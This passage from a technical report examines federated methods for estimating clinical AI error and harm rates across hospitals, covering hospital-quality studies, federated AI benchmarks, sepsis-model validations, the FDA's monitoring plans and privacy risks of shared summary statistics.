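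Across the 51 hospitals, borrowing reduced the standard error by 59% to 91%, with a median of 82%. The paper's conclusion gives the range as 36% to 88% without explaining the difference. To get an 82% reduction without borrowing, a hospital would need about 31 times as many patients of its own. The combined estimate showed a statistically significant effect of PCI on deaths at 45 hospitals, including 32 where the hospital's own records had not shown one.

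The top of that range is a little suspicious. A 91% reduction would normally take about 120 times as many patients, but the whole study had only 51 times as many as the average hospital. That hospital may have been small, with an unusually noisy estimate of its own. The reported standard error may also be too low.

The results for length of stay were similar. Intervals became 65% to 87% narrower, and PCI patients stayed about two to four days less. The effect was significant at 90% of hospitals, compared with 59% when each hospital used only its own records. Han and colleagues counted a death in hospital as a stay of at least 26 days, so that hospitals whose patients died early wouldn't look efficient. This outcome therefore partly measures deaths.

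### Precise estimates can still be wrong

Han and colleagues write that precision improved without a noticeable loss of accuracy. They judged accuracy by how far the combined estimate was from the hospital's own estimate. This is a weak test because the hospital's own estimate could easily be off by five or six points through chance alone, and the penalty is designed to keep the combined estimate close to it.

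Their simulations are more informative. The version most like the real study had 50 hospitals and ten covariates, eight of them yes-or-no. Its 95% intervals contained the true effect in only about 82% of runs, even though the outcome and propensity models were correct. Borrowing made the intervals 54% shorter than the target's own but reduced the RMSE by only 28%.

In another version, where more of the hospitals had patients like the target's and all ten covariates were continuous, coverage was about 96%. So the intervals in the real study may be about right or much too narrow, and it is hard to tell which from the real records.

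The penalty can't detect bias shared by every hospital, because the hospitals' estimates still agree with one another. Doctors decide who gets PCI using information that Medicare claims don't fully record. Also, if a patient dies before doctors can perform PCI, the death counts against medical management, and the study's listed exclusions don't remove such patients. This makes PCI look better than it is at all 51 hospitals. Han and colleagues note that their result supports the conventional view that PCI reduces deaths, but a biased comparison could produce the same result.

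The federation was also an imitation. One team had all the records and divided them by hospital, which removed several difficulties that a real network would face:

- Medicare records deaths wherever they happen. A hospital sees only some of the deaths that occur after its patients go home.
- The researchers had a full year of each patient's earlier claims from every provider, with the same definitions applied throughout.
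- They kept one admission per patient, so nobody counted twice.

A hospital network could get some of this by linking its records to a death registry, but no such registry exists for most harms from AI, such as a delayed diagnosis.

### Estimating one hospital's death rate

Besides treatment effects, Han and colleagues estimated what each hospital's death rate would be if all its patients had PCI, and what it would be if none did. These estimates are the part of the study most relevant to AI harm because each is a single average, like a harm rate, but the abstract gives them less attention than the treatment effects.

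Borrowing data from other hospitals to estimate a single average requires similar patients to have the same expected outcome at every hospital. But the purpose of the study was to find differences in quality between hospitals, and there would be none if this assumption held at all 51. Han and colleagues reply that the assumption is sufficient but not necessary, because the weights can screen out hospitals that violate it severely.

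Hospitals that violate it mildly stay in the estimate and pull the target's result towards their own. The results may show this effect. Based only on their own records, the average PCI death rate was 4.2% for not-for-profit teaching hospitals and 8.2% for non-teaching hospitals in the for-profit and other group. With borrowing, the rates were 4.6% and 7.5%, so the gap shrank from 4.0 percentage points to 2.9. Some of the original gap was probably noise, which borrowing is supposed to remove, but some may have been a real difference in care. For medical management, the spread between types of hospital hardly changed.

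An audit of an AI system would have the same difficulty. It should find hospitals whose harm rates are somewhat above average, but borrowing information from other hospitals makes those rates look closer to average.

The study also found that none of the hospitals in the best quarter for PCI was in the best quarter for medical management. This could mean the two treatments need different skills. Han and colleagues consider another explanation, that some hospitals gave PCI to their healthier patients, which would lower the death rate after PCI and raise it among everyone else. They adjusted for several such differences, but could not adjust for any missing from the claims data. Similarly, an AI system would appear safer at a hospital that used it only on straightforward cases.

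### Vaccines in five regions

In the FACE paper, Han and colleagues compared the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines among veterans who had received two doses by late March 2021. They treated each of the five regions in turn as the target. FACE's standard errors were 26% to 67% smaller than those from the target region's records alone, and its estimates were closer to that region's own than estimates weighted by sample size were.

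Of the outcomes in the three studies, the deaths in this one are the closest to rare harm. Within 180 days of the second dose, between 0.06% and 0.37% of veterans had died with a COVID-19 infection, depending on the region and vaccine. Borrowing changed the conclusion about deaths in at least three regions.

This was possible because the regions were large. An average region had about 120,000 veterans, so a rate of 1 in 1,000 means about 120 deaths. The health system had also already recorded the infections and deaths, so nobody had to pay a clinician to review each case. A hospital that has paid clinicians to review 300 outputs of an AI system has far fewer cases from which to estimate a rate.

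FACE put the 180-day infection rate about one point lower with Moderna, and Han and colleagues say that the difference appeared consistent across regions. The raw figures are less consistent:

| Region | Pfizer | Moderna | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Atlantic | 2.81% | 1.93% | 0.88 |
| Southwest | 3.58% | 3.23% | 0.35 |
| Midwest | 2.25% | 2.08% | 0.17 |
| Continental | 2.97% | 2.36% | 0.61 |
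| Pacific | 2.80% | 1.43% | 1.37 |

In a region of average size, chance would typically move such a difference by only about 0.1 points, so the variation in raw differences between regions seems real. Adjusting for covariates could explain some of this variation, but probably not much, because the veterans who received each vaccine were similar within each region. Some of the consistency may come from the borrowing.

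The raw death rate was lower with Moderna in three regions and slightly higher in the Midwest and the Continental region. The Midwest is one of the places where FACE changed the conclusion about 180-day deaths, and that conclusion depends heavily on whether the other regions are a fair guide to the Midwest.

All five regions belong to one health system, so their recording practices probably differ less than those of unrelated hospitals. Researchers had also used veterans' records in an earlier national study of the same two vaccines (Dickerman and colleagues, 2021). Keeping the regions apart therefore seems to have been the analysts' choice rather than a necessity. The earlier study also found a lower risk with Moderna, which mildly supports the direction of the result, but it isn't independent evidence because it drew on the same health system and could be biased by the same unrecorded differences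 between veterans.

### Hip fractures across eight years

*A New Targeted-Federated Learning Framework for Estimating Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects* has the most realistic separation of records of the three studies, though its sites are years instead of hospitals. The research team had Medicare records for 2017, and a collaborator had those for 2010 to 2016. The team wanted to know how older Black patients recovered from a hip fracture in 2017, but had only 464 such patients. Each of the seven earlier years had between 137 and 219 patients.

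The patients had either internal fixation, in which surgeons fix the broken bone in place, or arthroplasty, in which they replace part or all of the joint. In every version of the analysis, fixation was associated with a higher rate of poor recovery than arthroplasty, and the effect differed between men and women. Borrowing from earlier years narrowed the intervals and made the association between earlier dementia and poor recovery statistically significant, which it had not been in the 2017 data alone.

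The selection step compared each earlier year with 2017 and kept all seven, but with groups this small, that isn't strong evidence that the years were alike. If 30% of patients recovered poorly and half had each operation, a group of 200 would have an even chance of exclusion only if its odds ratio were about double or half the 2017 figure. In the paper's simulations, the selection step also detected fewer unsuitable sources when they differed only mildly from the target, and the intervals then contained the true value less often than they should have.

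The study also provides little evidence about correcting for differences between patients. The mix of ages and the share with dementia changed over the years, and weighting balanced both well, but the estimates were about the same without it.

An unmeasured factor that influences the choice of surgery could affect all eight years alike. The authors acknowledge that surgeons often choose the operation according to the fracture, and that claims don't consistently record details such as fracture severity. Their covariates don't include where the bone broke, even though the study covered two types of fracture that surgeons often treat differently.

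Using earlier years as sources could suit an AI audit, since a hospital might want to use last year's reviewed cases to estimate this year's error rate. This would avoid differences between hospitals in how they define an error, but not changes over time, and a new version of the AI system would be a large change.

### Checks against a known answer

Researchers could compare a federated estimate with several known answers, which test different things. One is the result of analyzing all the records together. In *Federated target trial emulation for time-to-event outcomes via POLARIS*, Wang, Lei and colleagues (2026) call their method "pooled-equivalent", which presumably means it is meant to reproduce that result. Comparing the federated and pooled results is useful for checking the arithmetic and seeing what is lost when sites send summaries instead of records. It can't detect bias from unmeasured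 differences between patients, because the pooled analysis has the same bias.

The main results of the three applications agree in direction with earlier research or accepted medical opinion. For the heart-attack and hip-fracture studies, an ordinary analysis of one site's records would often have agreed just as well. A randomised trial would be a better check on a treatment effect, but the main results include no numerical comparison with a trial or a pooled analysis.

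The best check on an estimate of an AI system's error rate is the target hospital's actual outcomes. Researchers can hide those outcomes, estimate the rate from other hospitals' records, and then compare the estimate with the actual rate. This tests the weights and the exchangeability assumption together, because the hidden outcomes reflect any differences between the target and the other hospitals.

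The benchmark by El-Hay, Reps and Yanover, described earlier, comes closest to this. Its estimates of the area under the curve were within 0.03 of the true value in 95% of tests, which is decent evidence that summary statistics can be enough to predict how well a model ranks patients at another site.

The same method may not predict how many patients a model misses. In the lung-cancer example, the area under the curve was almost the same in both populations, but sensitivity differed by 23 points. The 95% figure describes how the errors were distributed across one set of tests. It isn't a bound that holds with 95% probability at the next hospital, where the patients or records may differ in ways those tests didn't include.

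None of these studies of real records tests how often an upper limit on a harm rate falls below the true rate, the error that matters most for a certificate.

Medicare data would allow a reasonable first attempt. The heart-attack study used a 20% sample, so the average hospital had 218 patients in the study and roughly 870 outside it. Someone with the full records could estimate each hospital's overall 30-day death rate from its sample and information from the other hospitals, then compare that estimate with the death rate among the patients left out. How doctors chose between PCI and drugs wouldn't matter, because the comparison uses overall death rates, not treatment effects.

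The comparison would have to allow for chance variation among the patients left out, whose death rate would have a standard error of about one percentage point. With that allowance, valid one-sided 95% limits should be too low at about two or three of the 51 hospitals. Limits that were too low at ten hospitals would be strong evidence that borrowing makes them unreliable. Even a good result would apply to an outcome that affects about 10% of patients, roughly 100 times as common as a harm that affects 1 in 1,000.

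## How institutions evaluate AI jointly now

Hospitals already evaluate AI systems together without pooling their records, but they use simpler statistics than the estimators described so far. The evaluations below score the AI system separately on each site's patients, without reweighting one hospital's patients to resemble another's. Most of them measure accuracy rather than harm.

### Sending the model to the data

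MedPerf is an open platform for testing medical AI on scans and records that stay at the hospital. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (2023) introduced the platform, which is now a project of MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks.

In the process MLCommons describes, a committee first defines the benchmark and the data it needs. Each hospital then receives the model in a container, a package with the software the model depends on, so it should run the same way on any computer. Another program converts the hospital's data to the required format. An evaluation program then scores the model's output on the hospital's own computers, and the hospital sends back the scores instead of the scans. MLCommons reports that researchers can test several models this way in hours instead of months.

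The Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge worked in much the same way. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (2025) reports how 41 models for outlining brain tumours performed in 2022 on MRI scans from 32 institutions on six continents. The organisers scored each outline by its Dice coefficient, which is twice the volume shared by the AI's outline and the expert's, divided by the sum of the two volumes. If each outline contains 10 ml of tissue and they share 8 ml, the score is 0.8. Experts who outline the same tumour score about 0.83 against each other.

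The top-ranked model's median score was above 0.9 at most institutions, but it did worse at a few and failed on individual scans at others. Some of the institutions with failures had contributed other patients' scans to the training data, so unfamiliarity with a hospital can't explain all the failures. The leading models scored about the same at any given institution, but their scores varied much more between institutions. A hospital would therefore learn more from testing one good model on its own scans than from the models' overall ranking.

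Typical failures included marking swelling caused by a different disease and missing small spots of tumour separate from the main tumour. A missed spot could plausibly harm a patient, but it barely lowers the Dice score. If the AI outlines a 50 ml tumour perfectly and misses a separate 0.5 ml spot, it still scores 0.995.

These scores provide neither an error rate nor a bound on one. To get an error rate, the organisers would have to decide how poor an outline counts as an error and have each institution count its errors. Some institutions had fewer than 40 cases, and even 40 cases without an error would show only that the rate is below 7.2%. Adjusting for differences between institutions would also have been hard, because the organisers had little information about the patients and scanners behind the test scans. They note that privacy concerns often keep such details unavailable.

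### Weeks of setup and faulty reference answers

Running all 41 models on 100 patients took 86 hours on one graphics processor, or about 75 seconds per model per patient. Getting the software to work at every institution was harder and took several weeks, because the organisers had to troubleshoot remotely through log files, emails and video calls. Five institutions could run only some of the models, partly because of incompatible graphics processors.

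A competition can tolerate this, but a monitoring network would have to keep the software working for years. The FeTS organisers warn that changes in staff, hardware or software at any site could make a long-running benchmark hard to maintain.

Errors in the reference outlines were a more serious problem for measuring an error rate. One organiser inspected 1,201 outlines from 16 institutions and found major errors in 125, or 10.4%. Excluding the faulty cases didn't significantly change the challenge's results. But if the AI made errors on 2% of scans, and every faulty reference also counted as an AI error, the measured error rate would be about 12%.

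The organisers found that they could look for faulty references with little effort by ranking cases according to how well a leading model agreed with the reference. The 20% of cases with the worst agreement contained 54% of the major errors. But an auditor who corrected only those cases would bias the result in the AI's favour, because nobody would recheck the cases where the AI and the reference had made the same mistake. The auditor could avoid this by also rechecking a random sample of the other cases and weighting that sample to represent all of them, as in the earlier example of reviewing flagged and unflagged outputs.

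A second study, FeTS 2.0, uses MedPerf to train and test models on patients already treated for glioblastoma, a type of brain tumour. By August 2024, 51 institutions had joined. An expert at each institution has typically outlined the tumours, and MLCommons acknowledges that differences in experience lead to inconsistent reference outlines. The group is considering a central pool of experts who would work remotely on every institution's scans. In an audit of AI errors, such a pool would address the problem of reviewers applying different standards.

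Hospitals would also need rules about who may run whose code. *A Pragmatic Framework for Federated Learning Risk and Governance* (2026) proposes detailed reviews for academic medical centres that train models together, including checks on the people who control the software. It leaves each centre to monitor a deployed model under its ordinary practice, so hospitals that want to monitor a model jointly would have to work out many of the rules themselves.

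### A sepsis model at nine hospitals

Epic Systems, an electronic health records company, sells a model that warns staff which patients are at risk of sepsis. *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Lyons, Hofford and colleagues, 2023) examined the model at nine networked US hospitals. A University of Michigan summary, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, reports that the study used more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. The model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several health conditions.

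The researchers suggest that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients. This is plausible, but nine hospitals are too few to separate three explanations that probably occur together.

The explanation matters to anyone applying one hospital's results at another. If the model does worse on cancer patients at every hospital, reweighting by cancer diagnosis would correct for that. But if it does worse on all patients at hospitals with many cancer patients, perhaps because those hospitals order tests differently, exchangeability fails and reweighting by diagnosis wouldn't help. The hospitals' overall results can't distinguish these cases, so the hospitals would need to report results separately for patients with and without cancer.

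### The newer version at four health systems

Epic released a second version in 2022, and 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it at four US health systems in the period right after each one switched it on. Each site ran the analysis separately and shared no patient data.

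| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Encounters with sepsis, before exclusions | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
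| Flagged encounters with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded from the analysis | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The 95% intervals for the area under the curve are only about ±0.01, so chance doesn't explain the gap between Michigan and MetroHealth. But they are little help in predicting performance at a hospital outside the study. If we treat the four systems as a random draw from a normal distribution of health systems, the 95% prediction interval for a fifth system's area under the curve runs from about 0.71 to the maximum of 1. Adding patients at the same four sites would hardly narrow it, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from having only four sites.

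Wong and colleagues offer several explanations. The model probably recognises sepsis that patients arrive with more easily than sepsis that develops in hospital. The two systems with weaker results contributed only specialist referral centres, whose patients tend to have more complicated illnesses. These explanations fit the data, but the study didn't test them by adjusting one site's results to reflect another's patients.

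The exclusions also affect the comparison. Following Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available yet, and left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that time. A hospital that wants to know how many septic patients got no useful warning would count these excluded patients as missed. At the same thresholds, the share of cases caught would then fall from 60% at every site to about 42% at Michigan, 51% at Oregon, 54% at Emory and 48% at MetroHealth.

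Borrowing results between these sites is also difficult because they weren't running quite the same model. Each had fine-tuned it on its own past patients. To estimate how Emory's version performs at Emory using Michigan's records, Michigan would have to run Emory's version on Michigan's patients and then reweight the results. Platforms like MedPerf can run one site's model at another, so this is feasible in principle, but the vendor would have to allow it.

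### When the measure changes the result

The records define sepsis partly by what doctors do. A patient counts as having a suspected infection only if someone orders a culture and gives antibiotics. An alert that prompts a doctor to do both can help get the patient recorded as having sepsis, which makes the model look more accurate. In the earlier example, the effect was the opposite, because nurses prevented sepsis and made correct alerts look like false alarms. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed close to their historical level after the switch, which is somewhat reassuring. However, the older version was sending alerts before the switch, so the historical level isn't a baseline without AI.

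Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, compared three common definitions of sepsis in 198,494 encounters. The model's performance varied substantially between them and was best under Sepsis-3, which Wong and colleagues used.

The choice of what counts as one prediction can matter even more. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the second Epic version in 31,951 hospitalisations. The area under the curve was 0.86 using each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 when every score was counted separately. That difference is more than twice the gap between the best and worst health systems in the four-site study. Hospitals would have to agree on the unit as well as the definition before comparing their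 results.

None of these studies measures harm from the model. Wong and colleagues say they didn't design their study to evaluate effects on outcomes such as deaths. That evaluation would require comparable patients without the alerts, and the sites couldn't turn the alerts off because clinical care relied on them.

### Notes written by language models

Ambient scribes listen to a clinic visit and draft the doctor's note with generative AI. Studies of them often focus on workload. For example, *Beyond Time Saved* (2026) describes a multisite study that found modest reductions in the time doctors spent on records and a modest increase in weekly visits.

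The error figures here come from a smaller pilot, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them. They looked for omissions, invented content, accidental additions and bias, and rated how much harm each error could do if uncorrected. A later review, *Beyond accuracy and time saved* (2026), reports that 18% of the notes had omissions, 11.5% had invented content, and 5.3% had an error that could have caused serious or imminent harm.

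That last figure corresponds to 19 notes. The exact one-sided 95% upper limit is about 7.7% if the 356 notes are independent and represent all 7,545. Independence is doubtful because the notes came from only 31 physicians, and the scribe may do much worse with some than with others. If the physicians chose which notes to rate, they may also have favoured ones that looked wrong.

Even a valid limit of 7.7% would apply only to *potentially* harmful errors in drafts, which physicians then edit. The median share of text they changed was 9%. Measuring the harm rate would require counting the serious errors that survived editing and then injured a patient. That rate could be far below 5.3%, but the pilot can't show how far.

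Clinical AI in general is rarely evaluated on patient outcomes. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched a trial registry and a database of medical papers for studies of AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by December 2025. Lunde linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials and found evaluations of outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmissions for only 3. The search may have missed studies that didn't name the device, but it would have to have missed a great many for outcome evaluations to be common.

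### The FDA's plan to track devices in hospitals

On 18 November 2026, Marcus Schabacker, the president of ECRI, said the FDA had contracted the organisation to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in real use. ECRI was looking for US hospitals to help build it. Schabacker gave no timetable, contract value or hospital names, as Health Data Management reported in *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI (2026) followed with a formal announcement on 3 December.

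Yesil (2026) reports in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* that a group of hospitals will advise on the work and that recruitment runs until March 2027. ECRI will analyse 12 months of data from devices in use, then publish interactive dashboards and evaluation reports. Yesil doesn't mention federated estimates, adjustment for differences between hospitals' patients, or a bound on an error or harm rate. The plan is at an early stage, so ECRI could still add them.

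Adjustment would matter a lot for public dashboards. A dashboard showing the raw error rates from the earlier two-hospital example would make hospital B look almost twice as bad as hospital A only because B treats older patients.

ECRI will also have to be selective. Yesil puts the number of authorised AI devices at over 1,600. Certifying a harm rate below 1 in 1,000 for each, with 3,000 clean cases per device, would take 4.8 million reviewed cases. The American Hospital Association, which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health care organisations, responded to an FDA call for comments on measuring real-world performance with the *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025). According to 24x7 Magazine, the association asked the FDA to concentrate on higher-risk devices, a request this caseload supports, and to address the lack of resources at rural hospitals and at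 safety-net hospitals, which treat many patients who can't pay.

If those hospitals can't afford to take part, the network's results will come mostly from better-funded hospitals. A rural hospital would then be a target site that has checked none of its own cases. Paying for even a few hundred reviews of randomly chosen cases at such hospitals might be more useful than adding another large hospital.

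Schabacker also questioned how much protection patients get from a clinician who only glances at an AI-read X-ray. The harm from an AI's errors depends on how many of them reviewers catch. If the AI errs on 1% of X-rays and reviewers catch 90% of the errors, 1 in 1,000 X-rays has an uncaught error. If they catch 80%, the figure doubles to 2 in 1,000, even though the AI is just as accurate. A network that wants to estimate harm should therefore measure the reviewers' catch rate at each hospital as well as the AI's errors.

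Another project may give the FDA better statistical tools. The University of Maryland's *New UMD-FDA Collaboration to Advance Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* announces joint research on ways to assess the reliability of AI devices before and after deployment. But any system limited to medical devices would leave out some health AI, because the FDA regulates only a subset of these applications as devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

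The FDA already has a federated network for drugs, called Sentinel. Insurers and health systems keep their own records, run the agency's analysis programs and return summaries, often adjusted for differences between treated and untreated patients. Doing the same for AI would require records of which patients an AI system had handled, which insurance claims seldom include.

### Duties on sellers in Europe

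Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the provider of a high-risk AI system (the company that sells it) to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Hospitals and other users may supply some of those data. The article sets no maximum error rate and prescribes no statistical method.

Article 88 of the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation is closer to a statistical rule. Manufacturers must report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side effects if these could significantly affect the balance of a device's benefits and risks. The increase is measured against what the manufacturer had said to expect.

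Like the alarms described earlier, this test can miss a real increase when there are few cases. It can also raise a false alarm. If a company that sold mainly to hospitals like A starts selling to hospitals like B, its overall error rate will rise even though the AI hasn't changed. Neither article mentions federated estimates or adjustment for the mix of patients, though a manufacturer could use both to tell whether the error rate rose because the device got worse or because the patients were older.

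### Banks and AI developers

Banks have long measured rare losses together by sharing anonymised records of operational losses, including fraud, through an industry association called ORX. The records go into a central database, so the banks are pooling data rather than federating it. The database covers many kinds of losses, whether or not AI was involved.

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models and published the results. The companies chose the prompts and scenarios, so the tests show how a model can behave but not how often it harms the people who use it.

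To compare harm among their users, two developers would need a shared definition of harm and would need people or an automated grader to review a random sample of each product's conversations by the same standard. They would also have to adjust for who uses each product, which is difficult because people's ages are often unknown or false online. Many harms also happen after the conversation ends, when neither company would see them.

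## What the shared numbers reveal about patients

These methods are attractive mainly because patient records never leave the hospital. Han and colleagues call their hospital-quality method privacy-preserving because hospitals exchange only summary statistics, and only once. But summaries can still reveal facts about individual patients, and a working estimator needs more of them than its description suggests.

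### What leaves each hospital

In the 2023 paper that introduced MR_L1, Han and colleagues conclude that the sites share only the average covariates of the target's patients, in a single round. A source site can calculate its density-ratio weights from those averages, but finishing the estimate requires more information.

One gap is that the source has to send the target its fitted second regression, unless that regression is linear, because the estimator averages the regression's predictions over the *target's* patients.

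The step that weights the sites needs more. As printed, the penalized regression uses an influence-function value for every record at every site. These values look abstract, but they can give away a great deal. Take the earlier example in which hospital A is its own target, staff check a quarter of younger patients' cases and half of older patients' cases, and the outcome model gives risks of 2% and 8%. Apart from a known constant, each patient then has one of six values:

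| | Not checked | Checked, no error | Checked, error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | −0.012 | −0.092 | 3.908 |
| 65 and over | 0.048 | −0.112 | 1.888 |

Anyone who knows the models can use a patient's value to work out the patient's age group, whether staff checked the case, and whether the AI was wrong.

The sites can avoid sending these values. In their proofs, Han and colleagues split each source's influence function into a part for the source's patients and a part for the target's. The penalized regression then needs only sums of squares and products within each site. To calculate its own sums, though, the target must have each source's second regression, even a linear one. (The alternative is for the target to send out the covariances of its patients' data.) A working protocol for an error rate would therefore send at least these numbers:

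| From | To | Numbers | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Each source | Average of each shared covariate | To calculate the density-ratio weights |
| Each source | Target | Coefficients of the second regression | To average the predictions over the target's patients |
| Each source | Coordinator | Its summary and outcome corrections, their variance, and its number of cases | To complete the source's estimate |
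| Target | Coordinator | Its own estimate, its average prediction from each source's regression, the variances and covariances of these, and its number of cases | To weight the sites and calculate the interval |

If the target hospital is also the coordinator, it shares only its covariate averages, and the exchange takes one message each way. Han and colleagues may have this setup in mind. But the source hospitals still send coefficients, corrections and variances, and if every hospital takes a turn as the target, every hospital sends both these and its covariate averages.

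Blending the candidate models adds nothing to this list, because each site does that on its own records. If the sites choose the penalty $\lambda$ by cross-validation, as Han and colleagues do in the FACE paper, they may have to send ten more versions of the same statistics, one for the training part and one for the validation part of each of five data splits. Fixing $\lambda$ in advance avoids this.

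FACE gives a fuller list of the numbers that sites share. The target site sends its covariate averages and its outcome model's coefficients to the source sites. It also sends the coordinator its estimates and a covariance matrix for those estimates, averages and coefficients. Each source site returns its correction, a variance, and derivatives that measure how the correction changes with the target's numbers.

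With 20 covariates and a treatment effect to estimate, the covariance matrix covers 64 quantities and has 2,080 distinct entries. Some of these entries are easy to decode. For two yes-or-no covariates, anyone with the covariance and the two averages can calculate exactly how many patients have both features. Suppose that among 300 patients, 6 are over 90 and 15 have metal implants. If one patient is in both groups, the covariance is 0.0023, and if nobody is, it is −0.001. Someone who knows a 91-year-old patient at that hospital might learn about the implant this way.

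Simpler audits reveal much less about patients. To certify a harm rate by thinning, hospital A needs only the share of hospital B's patients in each age group, and it sends back two counts.

### Finding one patient in an average

Keeping records local limits who can copy them, but it puts no mathematical limit on what others can learn about patients from the released numbers. Koga, Chaudhuri and Page (2023) say in *Differentially Private Multi-Site Treatment Effect Estimation* that federated analysis does not provide privacy by itself, because other people can reverse-engineer the updates that sites send.

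The simplest attack is to subtract a hospital's earlier totals from its later ones. Suppose a hospital reports that exactly 20% of its 300 patients have diabetes. A week later it has one more patient and reports 20.266%. Multiplying each share by the number of patients gives 60 and then 61, so the new patient has diabetes. If the hospital updates the averages of 20 covariates, the same subtraction reveals the new patient's value for each one. If the hospital also updates the AI's error count, the subtraction reveals whether the AI was wrong about that patient.

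Rounding the shared numbers helps hide individual patients' diagnoses, but not reliably. A hospital with 61 diabetic patients out of 300 would report 20% to the nearest whole number. If the next patient has diabetes, the reported figure rises to 21% (62 out of 301); otherwise it stays at 20%.

Audits create many chances for this kind of subtraction. A hospital might rerun an analysis after a patient withdraws, or report one rate for everyone and another for everyone without a rare disease. Continuous monitoring is worse, because hospitals in the betting scheme described earlier send running totals to a coordinator, and a hospital that did so after every case would be reporting each patient's outcome. Sending totals in large batches would be safer, but alarms would be slower.

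### Attacks on larger sets of averages

An attacker with a single release can still try to work out whether a particular person is in the data. In 2008, Homer and colleagues showed this was possible for genetic studies that published only the average frequencies of many thousands of genetic markers. The attacker needed the person's DNA profile and a good idea of the frequencies in the general population. The US National Institutes of Health responded by removing such averages from open access.

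The attack works because each person pulls every average slightly towards their own values. One small pull is invisible, but thousands of them add up. For $d$ unrelated features and $n$ people, the evidence that a person is in the data is typically about

$$\sqrt{d/n}$$

standard deviations. With 30,000 markers and 300 people, that is 10 standard deviations, which is conclusive. With 20 covariates and 300 patients it is only about 0.26. An attacker who accepted a 5% false-alarm rate would then recognise about 8% of the patients who really were in the data, barely better than guessing.

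The 20 averages that the target hospital sends in MR_L1 are fairly safe from this attack if it releases them only once. Adding the 190 pairwise counts in FACE's covariance matrix raises the evidence to about 0.84 standard deviations, and the attacker would recognise roughly 21% of patients. The attack would be weaker on real covariates because they overlap in what they measure. The attacker would also need to know all 20 facts about a person already, and would learn only that the person was a patient there, though that could be harmful if the hospital is a cancer centre or a psychiatric hospital.

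In 2003, Dinur and Nissim proved that anyone who gets sufficiently accurate answers to enough overlapping questions can reconstruct almost an entire database. The US Census Bureau later found that it could reconstruct many individual records from its published 2010 tables, and it adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census. These attacks need far more numbers than one audit produces, but the total grows if a hospital answers new requests every month.

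Joint training allows a more direct attack. In each round, a site sends a gradient, which specifies how to adjust the model to fit the site's data better. For an ordinary logistic regression fitted to one patient, the gradient is the prediction error multiplied by the patient's covariates. The entry for the model's constant term is the error itself, so dividing the other entries by it recovers the covariates exactly. With 300 patients, the individual gradients are combined and the attack becomes much harder, though researchers have reconstructed recognisable images from the gradients of small batches. McWeeney (2026), in *A Pragmatic Framework for Federated Learning Risk and Governance in Academic Medical Centers*, warns that an attacker who compromises one participant can use this kind of attack to reach other participants' data, and that the central server needs protection even though it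 stores no records. One-shot methods such as FACE avoid the repeated exchange of gradients.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what *any* attacker can learn, including attackers with methods nobody has invented yet. The hospital adds random noise to whatever it releases, so that the result would have been almost as likely if one patient's record had been different. Stewardson, White and Groce (2026), in *Differentially Private Average Treatment Effect Estimation by Propensity Score Blocking*, give the standard definition. A randomised calculation $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if

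$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

for every set of outputs $S$ and every pair of datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's record. The number $\varepsilon$ is the privacy budget, and smaller values give more protection. The allowance $\delta$ is tiny, and with some kinds of noise it is zero.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient has an implant. With $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0$, the release can raise that to at most 73%. With $\varepsilon=5$ the limit is 99.3%, which gives the patient almost no protection. Differential privacy doesn't prevent people from learning general facts. If the audit shows that the AI errs on 8% of older patients, anyone can apply that figure to a particular older patient.

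The usual method is to add noise from a Laplace distribution whose scale is the largest change that one record could make to the released number, divided by $\varepsilon$. If that number is the share of 300 patients with some feature, one record can change it by at most 1/300. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the noise then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2/300$, or 0.47 percentage points. If the true share is 50%, the sampling error is 2.9 points, so the noise adds little to the total error.

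The noise grows quickly when a hospital releases many numbers, because their privacy budgets add up. With 20 yes-or-no covariates and a total budget of 1 split evenly, each average gets a budget of 0.05. The Laplace noise in each average then has a standard deviation of 9.4 percentage points, more than three times the sampling error. Gaussian noise is a little smaller here, at about 7.2 points with $\delta=10^{-5}$, but gives the slightly weaker guarantee. Laplace noise becomes as small as the sampling error only at about 3,200 patients.

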